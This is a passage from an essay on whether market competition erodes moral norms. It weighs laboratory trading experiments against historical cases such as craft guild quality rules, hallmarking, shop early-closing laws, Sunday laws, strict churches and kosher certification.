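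When people could trade only once, 16 percent tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing and cost the charity far more. When anyone could take over their trades, 83 percent tried to. A few unscrupulous people could not have produced a figure that high alone. To check this, Ziegler and his co-authors filled some markets with people whose earlier choices had been close to the median, and told them so. Those markets did just as much harm. Participants also traded more after learning that many people had traded in an earlier session.

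Participants considered the trading about equally inappropriate in every kind of market. They broke the norm while still believing in it, so a survey of their opinions would not have shown that compliance had collapsed.

Repetition may not explain all of Falk and Szech's result. Ziegler and colleagues had people decide alone as many times as others traded, and still found somewhat lower standards in markets where each person could trade once. It also isn't clear how strong a norm has to be to withstand the replacement argument. Ziegler and colleagues cite an experiment by Bartling and Özdemir in which participants did not use the argument when a social norm condemned the selfish choice, but most participants in the UNICEF experiment condemned that choice too.

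### Paying extra for a harmless product

In the experiments described so far, every trade did harm. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) let traders choose a harmless product instead. In the Swiss markets, six sellers faced five buyers for 24 rounds, and the product was worth 50 to a buyer (Bartling and Weber 2013, an earlier version of the paper). Sellers could make a harmless version at a cost of 10, or a version that cost them nothing but took 60 from a bystander. If everyone cared only about money, only the harmful version would sell.

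The harmless version made up 44 percent of purchases, and its share did not fall significantly over time. Buyers paid 2.7 more for it in the first six rounds and 4.8 more in the last six. The later premium covered about half the extra cost, so a seller still earned about 5 less on each harmless product sold. Sellers presumably accepted the lower profit because of their scruples, although harmless products may also have been more likely to sell.

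When Bartling and Weber added two more sellers, prices fell and the harmless share rose to 54 percent, though the increase was small enough to be due to chance. They suggest that lower prices leave buyers more money to spend on avoiding harm. Bartling, Valero and Weber later raised buyers' incomes in a similar experiment, and the share of responsible purchases rose, which supports Shleifer's assumption that people buy more ethical conduct as they get richer. In Pigors and Rockenbach's *Consumer Social Responsibility* (2015), responsible production raised profits for sellers with competitors, provided they did not charge too much, but lowered profits for a monopolist.

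Buyers' willingness to pay for harmless products depends heavily on where they live. In an interview with Le Goff (*Sustainable Consumption*), Bartling put these products' market share at about 50 percent in Switzerland and between 15 and 20 percent in China. Yet Chinese and Swiss participants showed equal concern for others when they made decisions outside a market. They seem to have differed in what they considered acceptable conduct in a market, and such views can change quickly. When Chinese participants could discuss the issue before trading, the harmless products' share rose to nearly 50 percent.

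Gomez Martinez and Onderstal (2024), in *Can Collaboration Promote Corporate Social Responsibility?*, let two sellers agree on which version of a product to offer while still competing on price. These agreements had no significant effect on the share of harmless products.

### Forty-five experiments at once

Each of these results depends on how one team chose to define competition and moral behaviour. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) measured how much such choices matter. They invited research teams to design an online experiment that compared people who competed with people who did not, using real money and no deception. They received 95 designs and picked 50 at random, of which 45 went ahead. In January 2022, they randomly assigned 18,123 people to these designs, about 400 to each. Because they had registered the analysis in advance and counted every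 completed design, no team could drop a disappointing result.

The designs varied widely. In one, people solved puzzles for £0.10 each and reported their own scores, and competitors earned another £0.70 if they reported more than a rival. In a second, the best of 25 players at a computer task won £10, and everyone then decided how much of £0.50 to give to charity. In a third, experimenters awarded symbolic medals and then let players spend a little money to raise or lower one another's earnings.

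On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse. Huber and colleagues estimate the effect at −0.086 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.144 to −0.027. A standard deviation measures how much people ordinarily differ from one another. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had not competed would behave better about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if competition had no effect. In the mouse experiment, the gap between deciding alone and trading is about 0.6 or 0.7 standard deviations, at least seven times as large.

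The results varied more between designs than chance could explain. The true effects had a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the average effect. If they follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten. Of the 45 experiments, seven gave at least suggestive evidence that competition made behaviour worse, two gave at least suggestive evidence that it made behaviour better, and 36 gave no clear evidence. Huber and colleagues calculate that one experiment with a randomly chosen design could plausibly produce an effect anywhere from −0.48 to 0.31. A striking result from a single design, such as that of the mouse experiment, is therefore weak evidence about competition in general.

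Nobody knows why the designs produced different results. Shleifer's argument implies that competition should do most damage when misconduct helps people win, as it did in 26 of the designs. Huber and colleagues found no clear sign of this, though they had little statistical power to detect it. Whether misconduct helped people win, the type of moral behaviour and the presence of a cash prize together explained only 6.4 percent of the variation. The estimated average effect may be slightly too large, because in four designs different numbers of people dropped out of the two groups. Without those designs, the estimate shrinks to −0.066.

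Competition might even strengthen some moral commitments. In *Markets and morality*, Chen and Reinhart (2025) randomly assigned workers in several countries to different market conditions. In low-income countries, workers paid by tournament came to believe more strongly that some acts are wrong whatever good they do. But this was a change in stated beliefs, and the UNICEF experiment shows that such beliefs may do little to restrain a trader.

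### Does losing make people cheat?

One of the 45 teams suspected that losing makes competitors less moral. *Does competition make us less moral?*, an article in The Conversation by a member of that team, describes how pairs of people competed at guessing numbers and then each played a separate game that tested their honesty. The losers became more dishonest, with an effect of −0.34 (more than 2 centimetres on the height scale), while the winners did not change. But the team found this only by exploring its data afterwards, and the pooled study did not test it.

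Other evidence is mixed. Necker studied a two-round contest in which losers of the first round cheated more in the second, and winners tended to cheat less. In *Does competitive winning increase subsequent cheating?*, Colman, Pulford and colleagues (2022) tried to replicate a well-known experiment in which winners cheated more, but they found no link between cheating and either winning or losing.

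If losing does make people cheat, norms are most at risk in firms that are falling behind. Armstrong's racing model predicts something similar, but in the model a weaker team cuts safety because doing so might win the race. The losers in the guessing game could not change the result by cheating afterwards, so resentment or a wish for compensation would explain their behaviour better than strategy.

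### From a fifteen-minute game to a firm

None of these participants could go bankrupt. A seller in the Swiss markets who sold nothing in a round still kept the 100 points they started with. Experiments in the 45-team study could last at most fifteen minutes and pay an average bonus of at most £1.70. These experiments can therefore show people adapting to competition but not competition driving scrupulous firms out of business, and real firms may face much greater pressure.

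Reputation works in the opposite direction to bankruptcy. Bartling and Weber hid sellers' identities and shuffled their offers every round, so buyers could not return to an honest seller or avoid a dishonest one. Huber and colleagues also required anonymity. Anonymity removes the sanction that Posner and Rasmusen thought most reliable, the loss of future business. Outside the laboratory, journalists, regulators and employees can also expose a firm, a risk no participant faced. Because bankruptcy and scrutiny push in opposite directions, simply scaling the laboratory figures up or down cannot correct for both.

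Behaviour in the laboratory has some connection with behaviour outside it. Bartling told Le Goff about a study of Brazilian fishermen by his colleague Ernst Fehr. Fishermen who cooperated more in a laboratory game also used nets with wider mesh, which let young fish escape. But this is evidence about individuals, and it may not apply to firms, because a firm's owners can replace its manager.

The replacement argument applies more easily to firms, because managers can reason as the traders did. But in the UNICEF experiment, the argument was true by design whenever others were willing to trade. Only data from actual markets can show how far it is true of a real firm.

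## Historical cases: quality rules of craft guilds

Craft guilds had quality rules for centuries in trades where a producer could save money by breaking them. A craft guild was an association of masters, the artisans who owned the workshops in a trade. By the thirteenth century, practising a trade in most European towns required a licence from its guild, and this remained true for another 300 to 600 years (Ogilvie 2014, *The Economics of Guilds*).

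A boy usually spent several years as an apprentice for little or no pay, then several more as a journeyman working for wages. To become a master he often had to pay a fee and make a masterpiece, a sample of work for the guild to judge. Guild officers searched workshops, and inspectors measured finished cloth and attached a seal to the pieces that passed. Cloth without a seal was often illegal to sell. The officers could deface or confiscate the goods, fine the maker, and in principle expel him from the guild.

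Expulsion would have been a severe penalty, because nobody outside the guild could legally practise the trade. In *Frequently Asked Questions about Guilds*, Ogilvie puts the average entry fee at more than a year's income, and the grocers of sixteenth-century Paris charged a journeyman about nine years' wages. Restricting entry also gave masters profits that they would lose if expelled, so in theory a guild was well equipped to enforce quality.

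### The weavers of Wildberg

In *Guilds, efficiency, and social capital*, Ogilvie (2004) studied what the weavers' guild of Wildberg, a town in the Black Forest, did in practice, using the guild's account books, court minutes and merchants' papers. In the 1560s, country people in the region began to weave worsteds, a light woollen cloth, for export. Established weavers of heavier cloth lobbied for a monopoly on the new trade, and in 1597 those in Wildberg obtained a charter that covered the town and the surrounding villages.

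The guild fined nobody for poor quality in its first twelve years of accounts. It did fine seven people for infringing its monopoly and eleven for breaking its rules on labour. Quality fines became common after 1610, and over the whole period they outnumbered all other kinds put together, but they were small:

| Offence, 1598–1647 and 1666–1760 | Fines | Average fine (gulden) |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 357 | 0.36 |
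| Infringing the guild's monopoly | 84 | 0.75 |
| Breaking labour rules | 20 | 0.96 |
| Exceeding output limits | 9 | 0.94 |
| Breaking sealing rules | 69 | 0.56 |
| Offending the guild's honour or solidarity | 93 | 0.33 |

The fine for poor-quality cloth was about three days' earnings for a weaver. If inspectors caught one bad cloth in ten, a weaver gained from careless work whenever it saved him more than about a third of a day per cloth. The guild never considered expelling anyone for poor quality. By comparison, in 1669 a town court fined the weaver Hannss Schrotter a maidservant's annual wage for breaking his guild's rules by having a female servant weave.

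The inspectors were weavers themselves and had to judge their neighbours' cloth. In 1660 one asked to resign because the sealing was done badly and "when one says anything about it one incurs great enmity". By 1777 the job rotated among the masters every two years by seniority, so that each could collect the sealing fees.

From 1650, Wildberg's weavers had to sell all their cloth to an association of merchants and dyers in nearby Calw, at fixed prices and in fixed quantities. The association had to buy each weaver's quota whatever its quality, and could not pay one weaver more for better work. Bad cloth from one workshop could damage the reputation of all Wildberg cloth, but this shared risk gave the weavers little reason to be stricter, because a better reputation would have earned a careful weaver nothing extra. The guild also capped what its members could pay spinners, who responded by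 spinning fast and producing coarse, uneven yarn.

The best-documented case of undercutting involved a guild member, Jacob Zeyher. In 1661 the inspectors refused to seal his cloth, which he had been selling in Offenburg, outside the territory. They called it "absolutely terrible" and complained that he was doing the craft great injury by selling it very cheaply. Zeyher answered that his customers wanted it that way. They were repeat customers paying a low price, and the inspectors objected partly to that price, though Ogilvie allows that he may have been cheating them.

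Merchants did not trust the seal and were trying to set up their own inspections as early as 1642. In 1686 one travelled from Calw to measure the guild's sealing counter, which he suspected was too short, and the merchants later inspected the seal and the workshops regularly. The Calw association dissolved when the French wars ruined worsted exports in the late 1790s, but weaving survived in places well into the nineteenth century, and Württemberg did not abolish its guilds until 1864. The written rule therefore survived for more than 250 years, although compliance was doubtful for most of that time.

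### Competition from the villages

Wildberg's guild controlled the surrounding countryside, but the Flemish cloth towns had less reach. South of Ypres, one of the three great cloth towns of Flanders, villagers built an export industry between 1300 and 1600. *Jim van der Meulen, Woven into the Urban Fabric* (Ammannati, 2023), a review of a book on these villages, reports that rural entrepreneurs ran the industry without craft guilds or strict rules. They made cloth of medium quality, often from Spanish and Scottish wool. Ypres tried to reserve the making of good cloth for itself, but villages such as Nieuwkerke gradually escaped its restrictions, and the quality of their cloth rose over the same period.

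Munro (1998), in *The symbiosis of towns and textiles*, attributes the worst damage to Ypres's high-quality cloth industry to English taxes, and gives reasons to doubt that unregulated villages drove it out of business. Ypres and its sister towns Ghent and Bruges had no power to suppress villages that already held charters, and they tolerated a good deal of other rural weaving. They mainly opposed villages that imitated their own fine woollens. By the early fifteenth century, English wool made up about 70 percent of what it cost these towns to make a cloth before finishing, and export taxes came to nearly half the price of the better grades. English weavers bought the same wool untaxed, which gave them a cost advantage of 25 to 30 percent in medium-quality cloth, and dropping every guild rule could have done little to close that gap.

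Munro thinks guild rules helped the towns survive. When war closed their markets for cheap cloth in the fourteenth century, they moved into luxury woollens, whose reputation let them set their own prices. Guild inspection protected that reputation, and he credits the towns and their institutions with postponing the industry's decline by almost a hundred years. If he is right, wealthy buyers of Flemish woollens paid for the consistency that guild rules provided, whereas Zeyher's customers in Offenburg apparently did not.

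Cheap cloth sold well without guild inspection. The Flemish village of Hondschoote exported worsteds all over Europe and lacked even minimal quality controls until 1534. In the eighteenth century the West Riding of Yorkshire built Europe's most successful worsted industry on "cheap and nasty" cloth, which merchants examined when they bought it.

### Epstein and Ogilvie

Historians disagree about what guilds were for. S. R. Epstein argued in *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe* (1998) that their main purpose was to make training possible. A master who teaches an apprentice loses money at first and recovers it later, when the apprentice can do skilled work for low pay. The apprentice may leave before then, perhaps for a rival who paid nothing towards the training, or the master may take the cheap labour and teach very little. Epstein thought guilds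 held both sides to the contract and shared the costs of training among the masters.

In Epstein's account, quality control was a side benefit of guilds. He accepted that town authorities or merchants could guarantee the quality of cloth just as well, and gave Douai and Milan as examples. He also doubted that guilds had much monopoly power. In Vienna in 1736, only 32 percent of more than 10,000 master artisans belonged to a guild. This low membership is also evidence against the idea that guilds protected quality, because they had little control over nonmembers' work.

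Epstein drew on studies of many trades and towns, while Ogilvie started from one district's archives and compared that district with other regions. She thinks guilds existed mainly to raise their members' profits, part of which they passed to rulers in return for enforcement. One German weavers' guild spent the equivalent of 115 days of a master's earnings every year on lobbying and outside disputes. Guilds often put profit ahead of training too. In the mid-eighteenth century, fewer than half of the new masters in the Paris goldsmiths' guild had served a proper apprenticeship. A third were masters' sons who had not served one, and a quarter had bought or otherwise obtained special privileges. Wallis (2005), in *Apprenticeship, training and guilds in pre-industrial Europe*, agrees with Epstein that opportunism was a serious problem in apprenticeship, but finds little evidence that guilds solved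 it.

In *Craft guilds in the pre-modern economy*, Epstein (2008) replied that Ogilvie had wrongly treated Württemberg as typical of Europe. He also took the many quality fines at Wildberg as a sign that the guild cared about quality. In *Can We Rehabilitate the Guilds?*, Ogilvie answered that offences were common because the fines were too small to deter anyone. She pointed to similar leniency in London, where about 30 percent of the members of the Apothecaries' and Stationers' companies broke their rules in the early seventeenth century.

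The number of fines doesn't show whether inspection was reliable, because it depends on both how often weavers did bad work and how often inspectors chose to notice. The Wildberg total comes to about five fines every two years for a whole district, which could mean good cloth or lax inspection. The merchants' behaviour is better evidence. They had an interest in complaining, since they negotiated prices with the weavers, but they probably wouldn't have bothered with a second inspection if the first had been reliable.

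Ogilvie later widened the comparison to 17,384 observations of guilds in 23 European societies over nine centuries. Some of them don't fit either side's picture of a guild. 60 percent of Italian guilds had no training requirements, and where guilds ran apprenticeships, between a third and a half of apprentices dropped out. She finds that guilds inspected goods on a pass-fail basis. Goods that failed were illegal to sell, so poorer customers who would have accepted lower quality for a lower price turned to the black market. The regions with the strongest guilds had the slowest growth, though she warns that these regions had many other problems, such as wars and high taxes.

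The size of the database can make it seem more precise than it is. Most of the entries are descriptions of what a guild did or what an outsider thought of it, taken from other historians' work, according to a review of *The European Guilds*, the book based on the database. Quarrels leave more records than quiet compliance does, so the database probably overstates how often guilds failed. However, independent evidence from Italy supports Ogilvie on quality. Caracausi (2016), in *Information asymmetries and craft guilds in pre-modern markets*, studied a large set of quality disputes and found that a high-quality urban textile industry relied on private monitoring between buyers and sellers, and that when guilds did use their quality rules, the effect was generally harmful.

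### When the licences went

The long survival of guilds in much of continental Europe is weak evidence of how they would have done in open competition, because governments there protected them from rural rivals. Epstein argued that guilds never failed in competition and disappeared only because governments abolished them, which fits much of the continent. But in England, where the crown gave provincial guilds little support and industry could move beyond town walls, only a quarter of the guilds that existed in 1500 were left in 1600.

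France abolished its guilds in 1791, and tens of thousands of men and women applied to practise trades that guilds had closed to them. In Prussia, edicts of 1810 and 1811 opened most trades to anyone who paid a trade tax. Guilds could continue as voluntary clubs but could no longer stop outsiders from selling. A voluntary guild could still inspect its members' work, but a member who disliked the verdict could leave and keep trading.

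The evidence on entry is much better than the evidence on what happened to quality. When Aachen abolished its guilds in the early nineteenth century, cloth-making spread through the countryside and factories opened in neighbouring towns, so customers evidently kept buying unregulated cloth. But governments kept or restored checks where customers could not judge the goods themselves. Prussia still required proof of competence in some trades where bad work could be dangerous, such as pharmacy. France brought back compulsory testing of gold and silver in 1797, this time under state control.

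### Hallmarks on English silver

English law has required silver to be tested since 1300, when a statute of Edward I ordered the wardens of the goldsmiths' craft to check each piece before it left the maker's hands and to mark it with a leopard's head. Sterling silver must be 92.5 percent pure. A silversmith can profit by adding more copper, and a buyer cannot see the difference. Today the Hallmarking Act 1973 makes it an offence for a trader to describe an unmarked article as gold or silver, with exceptions such as very light pieces.

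The Goldsmiths' Company, a guild, has run London's testing from the start, so guild control alone cannot explain why Wildberg's seal failed. Part of the difference is that London's inspectors judged purity, a single number that anyone with the right equipment can measure again a century later, so a false mark may eventually be discovered. From 1478, London silver also carried a letter that changed each year, so a substandard piece could be traced to the official who had passed it. Wildberg's inspectors faced no comparable check until the merchants began to provide one.

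Hallmarking also allows cheap goods. A British jeweller can sell 9-carat gold, which is only 37.5 percent pure, as long as the mark shows the purity. A similar rule in Wildberg would have let Zeyher sell his cloth in Offenburg under a seal that identified it as a lower grade.

Hallmarking no longer depends on controlling who enters the trade. Anyone can register a maker's mark and send work to be tested at an assay office. In 1773 Parliament set up assay offices in Birmingham and Sheffield, two fast-growing towns where guilds were powerless or did not exist. Hallmarking is now a common rule. Every maker pays for testing, and a rival who skips it cannot legally sell the work as silver. A hallmark does not guarantee the workmanship, though, only the metal.

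### The German master's certificate

Germany removed entry control from many craft trades in 2004 and later partly restored it. Before the reform, anyone setting up independently in one of 94 trades generally needed a master craftsman's certificate, which requires passing a demanding examination. The reform dropped this requirement for 53 of the trades, including tiling, and kept it mainly for those in which poor work could endanger people or which trained many apprentices.

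The number of firms in the deregulated trades rose sharply, and many of the new firms had only one person. The reform does not explain all of that growth. Ten countries joined the European Union in May 2004, and their citizens could set up businesses in Germany years before most of them could freely take jobs there. Some of the new tilers would probably have come as employees if the law had let them.

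Far fewer people took the master's examination once they no longer needed it to open a business. Apprentice numbers in the deregulated trades also fell, as expected from Epstein's argument, since a person working alone seldom trains anyone. But they were also falling in many trades that still required the certificate, partly because there were fewer school leavers, so the reform can't explain the whole decline.

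The effect on quality is the hardest to measure, because nobody routinely inspects finished floors before and after the law changes. Trade associations reported more faulty work, but their members stood to gain from fewer competitors. Customers can see immediately whether a floor is level, but may not learn for years whether the tiler sealed the shower properly.

In 2020 Germany restored the certificate requirement in 12 of the 53 trades, including tiling. Firms already in business could carry on without a certificate, so the requirement kept out careful newcomers who lacked one but did not remove careless firms that had opened since 2004.

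## Historical cases: days of rest and religious observance

Craft guilds could fine members who broke the rules, but British shopkeepers who wanted to close earlier in the evening had no such power over one another. Campaigns for shorter hours began in the 1840s, and clerks in Manchester won a weekly half-holiday in about 1844, according to an MP in Hansard (1970), the official record of Parliament's debates. Progress in shops was slower. In 1886 a committee of MPs found that shop assistants in many districts worked as many as 85 hours a week, about 30 more than the law allowed in factories.

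John Lubbock, who led the campaign in Parliament, told a story to explain the difficulty, recorded in Hansard for March 1893. The drapers of one London district, with 250 shops, agreed to close earlier. Then a newcomer opened a shop and stayed open late to catch the evening trade. His neighbour soon did the same, and within a few weeks every shop was open late again except those of the association's committee. The newcomer had never joined the agreement, and the drapers had no way to keep him out.

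Lubbock was arguing for a law, and he did not name the district or the year. But the 1886 committee had also found that in many places a few individuals had kept most shopkeepers from closing early as they wished. The shopkeepers would have lost little trade by closing together, since Lubbock expected customers who came between eight and ten to come between six and eight instead. The drapers stayed open late as soon as they saw a neighbour's lights on, rather than closing early until they went bankrupt.

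Voluntary closing worked in some streets. According to Hansard (1903), an MP reported that expensive shops now closed at a reasonable hour and gave their assistants a half-holiday, and that shops for the middle classes had improved too. In the poorest shops, assistants still worked 80 to 90 hours a week. Wealthier customers could easily shop earlier, so a shop gained little by staying open late for them. Some even tried to punish shops for long hours. An 1890 newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, describes Englishwomen trying to organise a boycott. But a woman whose husband brought his wages home late on Saturday night needed shops to be open then.

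H. H. Asquith, the future prime minister, pointed out in the 1903 debate that co-operative stores served many of the same customers profitably and rarely worked their staff more than 65 hours a week. Some shopkeepers may therefore have overestimated how much they would lose by closing. However, customers owned the co-operatives, which gave them a reason to stay loyal, so a private shop in the same street might not have stayed profitable with the same hours.

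### From agreement to law

Parliament's first attempt, in 1886, limited shop workers under 18 to 74 hours a week but provided no inspectors. Local authorities could appoint inspectors from 1892, but by 1893 only 4 of 49 counties and 35 of 226 boroughs in England and Wales had done so.

Lubbock wanted a law that would let most of the shopkeepers in a district make the rest close early. The Commons rejected his bill in 1888, and two later bills ran out of parliamentary time. Lord Salisbury, the prime minister, complained in Hansard (1901) that philanthropists were speaking for working people who needed to shop late. He changed his mind after sitting on a committee that heard 86 witnesses, 62 of whom represented large trade interests.

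The Shop Hours Act of 1904 allowed local authorities to fix closing times if two-thirds of the shops affected agreed. The Shops Act of 1911 added a compulsory weekly half-holiday for assistants and regulated their mealtimes. Lubbock had always insisted that shopkeepers wanted legislation, but *Shopkeepers Volte Face* (1911), a cable from London printed in the Horowhenua Chronicle, reported that they were campaigning against the 1911 bill, objecting that it helped their assistants without shortening their own hours. The cable also reported that they now favoured early closing after strenuously resisting it, so Lubbock had probably exaggerated their enthusiasm.

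A wartime order finally imposed general closing hours in October 1916, and an Act of 1928 made them permanent. An MP complained that employers could still keep assistants working for hours after closing (Hansard, 1939). The law had ended competition over opening times, but shops could still compete by working their staff longer.

Parliament abolished compulsory weekday closing in 1994, and many supermarkets now stay open until ten or later. Early closing lasted for almost eighty years while the law prevented shops from staying open late to win customers from competitors. As a voluntary norm, it held only where there was little evening trade to win.

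### Two days closed instead of one

A rule that applies to everyone can also make a different norm harder to keep. All thirteen American colonies restricted trade or work on Sundays, and by the end of the nineteenth century nearly every state did. In 1959 Pennsylvania banned Sunday sales of clothing, furniture and many other goods. Abraham Braunfeld and several other Orthodox Jewish merchants in Philadelphia already closed from Friday evening to Saturday evening, and they recovered part of the lost trade by opening on Sundays. The ban forced them to close on both days, while their Christian competitors closed on one. Customers who used to come on Sunday could switch to Saturday, when only the competitors were open. Braunfeld said the law would put him out of business.

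The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the merchants by six votes to three in *Braunfeld v. Brown* (1961). Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that Pennsylvania's Sunday law did not forbid their religion and only made it more expensive to practise. The state could have exempted people who rested on another day, but Warren thought this might give them an advantage, since they would have Sunday's customers to themselves, and that other shopkeepers might then pretend to be religious. Justice William Brennan replied that 21 of the 34 states with general Sunday laws already had such an exemption, and that nobody had shown it caused them trouble.

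Warren's worry about impostors looks exaggerated. To claim the exemption, a shopkeeper would have had to close on Saturday, a busy day in Braunfeld's part of the city. But Braunfeld's prediction is also uncertain, because the courts dismissed his case without a trial and never examined his accounts. The case shows how a Sunday law could ruin a Sabbath-keeping shop, but it is not evidence of how many such shops failed.

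### What happened when the Sunday laws went

Lawmakers had weakened many Sunday laws with odd exceptions. In Arkansas, a shop could sell film and flashbulbs on a Sunday but not cameras. In the decades after 1961, most states repealed their laws or courts struck them down. In *The Church vs. the Mall* (working paper 2006, journal version 2008), Gruber and Hungerman used these repeals to measure what happens to churches when shops open on Sundays.

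They compared states that repealed their laws with states where nothing changed at the time. The main data came from a survey of 11,720 Catholics and Protestants between 1973 and 1998, in ten states that repealed and six that did not. The survey measured churchgoing on a scale from 0 (never) to 8 (several times a week). Repeal lowered attendance by 0.21 points, about 5 percent of the average. The share of people who went every week fell by about 15 percent, but the share who never went did not rise.

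Household surveys suggest that annual religious donations fell by $109, a quarter of the average. This estimate is shaky because only three states in those surveys repealed their laws, and it is not statistically significant once the calculation allows for similarities among people in the same state. The accounts of four large Protestant denominations are better evidence because they cover fifty years and many more repeals. They show that spending per member fell by 6.3 percent.

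To measure drinking, Gruber and Hungerman used a study that had followed the same young people since 1979 and asked about their churchgoing at the start. After repeal, the share of churchgoers who had recently had six or more drinks on one occasion rose by 5.5 percentage points compared with non-churchgoers in the same state and year, closing about half the gap between the two groups.

Gruber and Hungerman found no drop in churchgoing in the two years before states repealed their Sunday laws, and people did not leave other kinds of clubs and associations afterwards. This suggests that the decline in churchgoing after repeal was not part of an existing trend. The laws had apparently protected churchgoing, without requiring it, by keeping the alternatives closed. After repeal, regular churchgoers kept their religion but practised it less often, so counting the people who called themselves Christians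 would not have revealed the change.

### Saturday work and the five-day week

Many Jewish immigrants who came to American cities around 1900 found jobs in factories and shops that ran Monday to Saturday. To keep the Sabbath, they had to find an employer who closed on Saturdays, work for themselves or risk being fired. Many stopped keeping it, and some went to an early Saturday service before work. Like the London drapers, these workers mostly adapted, often while still believing in the norm.

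Observance later became much easier. The five-day week spread through American industry between the 1920s and the 1940s, and office workers with Saturdays off lose no pay by resting that day. Since 1972 federal law has also required employers to accommodate religious practice unless doing so causes undue hardship. In 2023 the Supreme Court made this exemption harder to claim by ruling that the burden on the employer must be substantial.

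For most employees, then, Sabbath-keeping is no longer a costly norm, so its survival among them is little evidence of how costly norms fare under competition. Most American Jews today do not keep the Sabbath strictly, so the lower cost did not restore the observance that had been lost. The five-day week made Sabbath-keeping more expensive for shopkeepers, because other people now have Saturdays free to shop and a store like B&H loses more sales by closing.

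### Why strict churches keep their members

Some religious groups thrive even though they demand sacrifices that seem to benefit nobody, such as wearing unusual clothing or giving up ordinary pleasures. *Sacrifice and stigma* (Iannaccone 1992) explains this without assuming that believers have special motives. Members of a congregation benefit from one another's enthusiasm and help, so free riders, who enjoy these benefits but contribute little, make the group worse for everyone else. A church cannot measure commitment directly, so it limits membership to people who follow a rule that demands sacrifice and is easy to check.

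Suppose that belonging to a church is worth 20 to a committed member if everyone else is committed too, but only 10 if half the members are free riders. Belonging is worth 5 to a free rider. If the church bans alcohol, and the ban lowers the value of membership by 6 for everyone, the free riders leave. The committed members now get 20 minus 6, or 14, up from 10. The ban helps them even if drinking is harmless. A ban that lowered the value by only 4 would have driven nobody out and left everyone worse off, while one that lowered it by more than 10 would have left the committed members with less than the 10 they had before.

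The rule is therefore useful because it is costly, which is not true of the rules on early closing or honest cloth. But a costly rule works this way only if the group offers members something outsiders can't get.

Communes are a good place to test the idea because their members share the work and anyone can shirk. *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) examined whether nineteenth-century American communes with more demanding rules and rituals lasted longer, using records of 83 communes. Greater demands went with longer survival among the religious communes, which Wilson numbers at 30 in *My Spiritual Journey Part 5*, but made no difference among the secular ones.

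The secular result is a problem for Iannaccone's argument, which should apply to any group with benefits to share. *Why religious communes succeed and secular ones fail* (Rees, 2009) suggests that worldly rewards alone were not enough to outweigh secular members' sacrifices. If so, costly rules can strengthen a group whose members already have a strong reason to stay, but can't supply that reason. Communes may also have had more rules because they lasted longer. A commune that lasts fifty years has more time to add requirements than one that breaks up after two, and it leaves better records of them.

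Bader, Mencken and Parker (2019), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone*, studied 454 modern American communes and found that religion had no significant direct effect on survival. They controlled for size, age and land ownership, each of which was related to survival. Controlling for age may hide part of religion's effect, because if religion helped some communes grow old, that help would be counted as an effect of age. The study also concerns religion in general, not how much each commune demanded of its members.

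Commune members could usually leave for ordinary jobs, so strict communes that lasted for generations kept a costly norm despite competition. The Shakers have required celibacy since the eighteenth century, but they have shrunk from several thousand members to a handful.

### Kosher food, from fraud to inspection

Kosher meat looks the same as other meat but sells for more, so a butcher can profit by selling other meat as kosher. In 1925 New York City's Department of Markets estimated that 40 percent of the meat sold there as kosher was not, and trade and consumer groups put the figure between 50 and 65 percent. The trade was also violent. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Super supervisors*, in 1914 a gunman paid by 13 distributors murdered Bernard Baff, a poultry dealer who had testified against price fixers.

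*Competitive Third-Party Regulation* (Lytton, 2014) traces how the kosher industry became reliable. In Europe, Jewish community councils had controlled entry to the trade by licensing butchers under government authority. That system could not work in America, where anyone who disliked a rabbi's ruling could join another synagogue or start one. Public inspection could not replace it either, because in the late 1930s the city and state together had 16 full-time inspectors for 18,000 kosher businesses.

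Packaged food made kosher certification cheaper. Kosher meat needs a trained slaughterer and supervision all the way to the shop, whereas a rabbi can approve a cake-mix factory and then return every few weeks or months. The manufacturer spreads the fee over many thousands of boxes, so it saves almost nothing by cheating. Certification may also attract customers. A manager at Duncan Hines recalled that sales of its cake mix rose by 40 percent within two months of certification, although certifiers had an incentive to repeat that story.

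The largest certifier, the Orthodox Union, certified 184 products in 1945 and more than 2,500 in 1970. It paid its inspectors fixed salaries whether or not a product passed, while many of its competitors were individual rabbis whom the manufacturers paid directly. Wildberg's weavers, by contrast, had inspected their own neighbours.

Certifiers also have reasons to watch one another. If one agency wrongly approves a vanilla extract, every ice cream made with it stops being kosher, including those that other agencies have approved. A scandal at one agency also makes shoppers doubt the rest. Religious Jews reinforce this shared exposure by reading ingredient lists closely and reporting mistakes, though they are only about 8 percent of Americans who buy food because it is kosher.

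New York State made more than 3,700 inspections of nearly 900 kosher food plants between 2005 and 2010 and found four violations. That rate is far lower than the 1925 figure of 40 percent, but the two aren't directly comparable because the earlier figure was for meat, and fraud was never as tempting in factories. Lytton also relies partly on the agencies' own records. The Orthodox Union certifies half a million products a year and acts on misuse of its symbol in about 50 cases.

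Competitors can still undercut kosher producers by selling food that isn't kosher or by faking a label. The norm lasts because customers pay for it and because mass production made it cheap to follow. Private inspection alone would not have been enough. A private auditor rated the Peanut Corporation of America "superior" shortly before its products caused a salmonella outbreak that killed nine people. No group of peanut buyers checked the auditor's work the way observant shoppers check the work of kosher agencies.

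### Owners who can afford to close

Chick-fil-A, an American chain of chicken restaurants, has closed on Sundays since its founder, Truett Cathy, opened his first restaurant near Atlanta in 1946. Its stand in Atlanta's football stadium stays closed on Sundays, even though the home team plays most of its games then. Other fast-food chains can and do take the Sunday business.

The Cathy family still owns Chick-fil-A, so there are no outside shareholders to demand Sunday sales. The chain can also afford to lose some sales, since its average restaurant sells more in six days than an average McDonald's sells in seven. A busy restaurant probably gives up more by closing than a quiet one does, so high sales don't show that closing costs the chain nothing. Against that, some customers will come on another day instead, and a guaranteed day off may attract better staff. The net cost is unknown because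 the whole chain closes, which leaves no seven-day branches to compare.

Slack can also let a firm take up a norm it did not start with. Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops, opened on Sundays until its founder, David Green, began closing the stores that day for religious reasons in the late 1990s, when the company was already large and profitable. Many other profitable, family-owned retailers stay open all week, so slack explains only how Green and the Cathys can afford to close on Sundays. They do so because of their faith, and a new owner who did not share it could open on Sundays straight away.

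## Historical cases: working hours, child labour and factory safety

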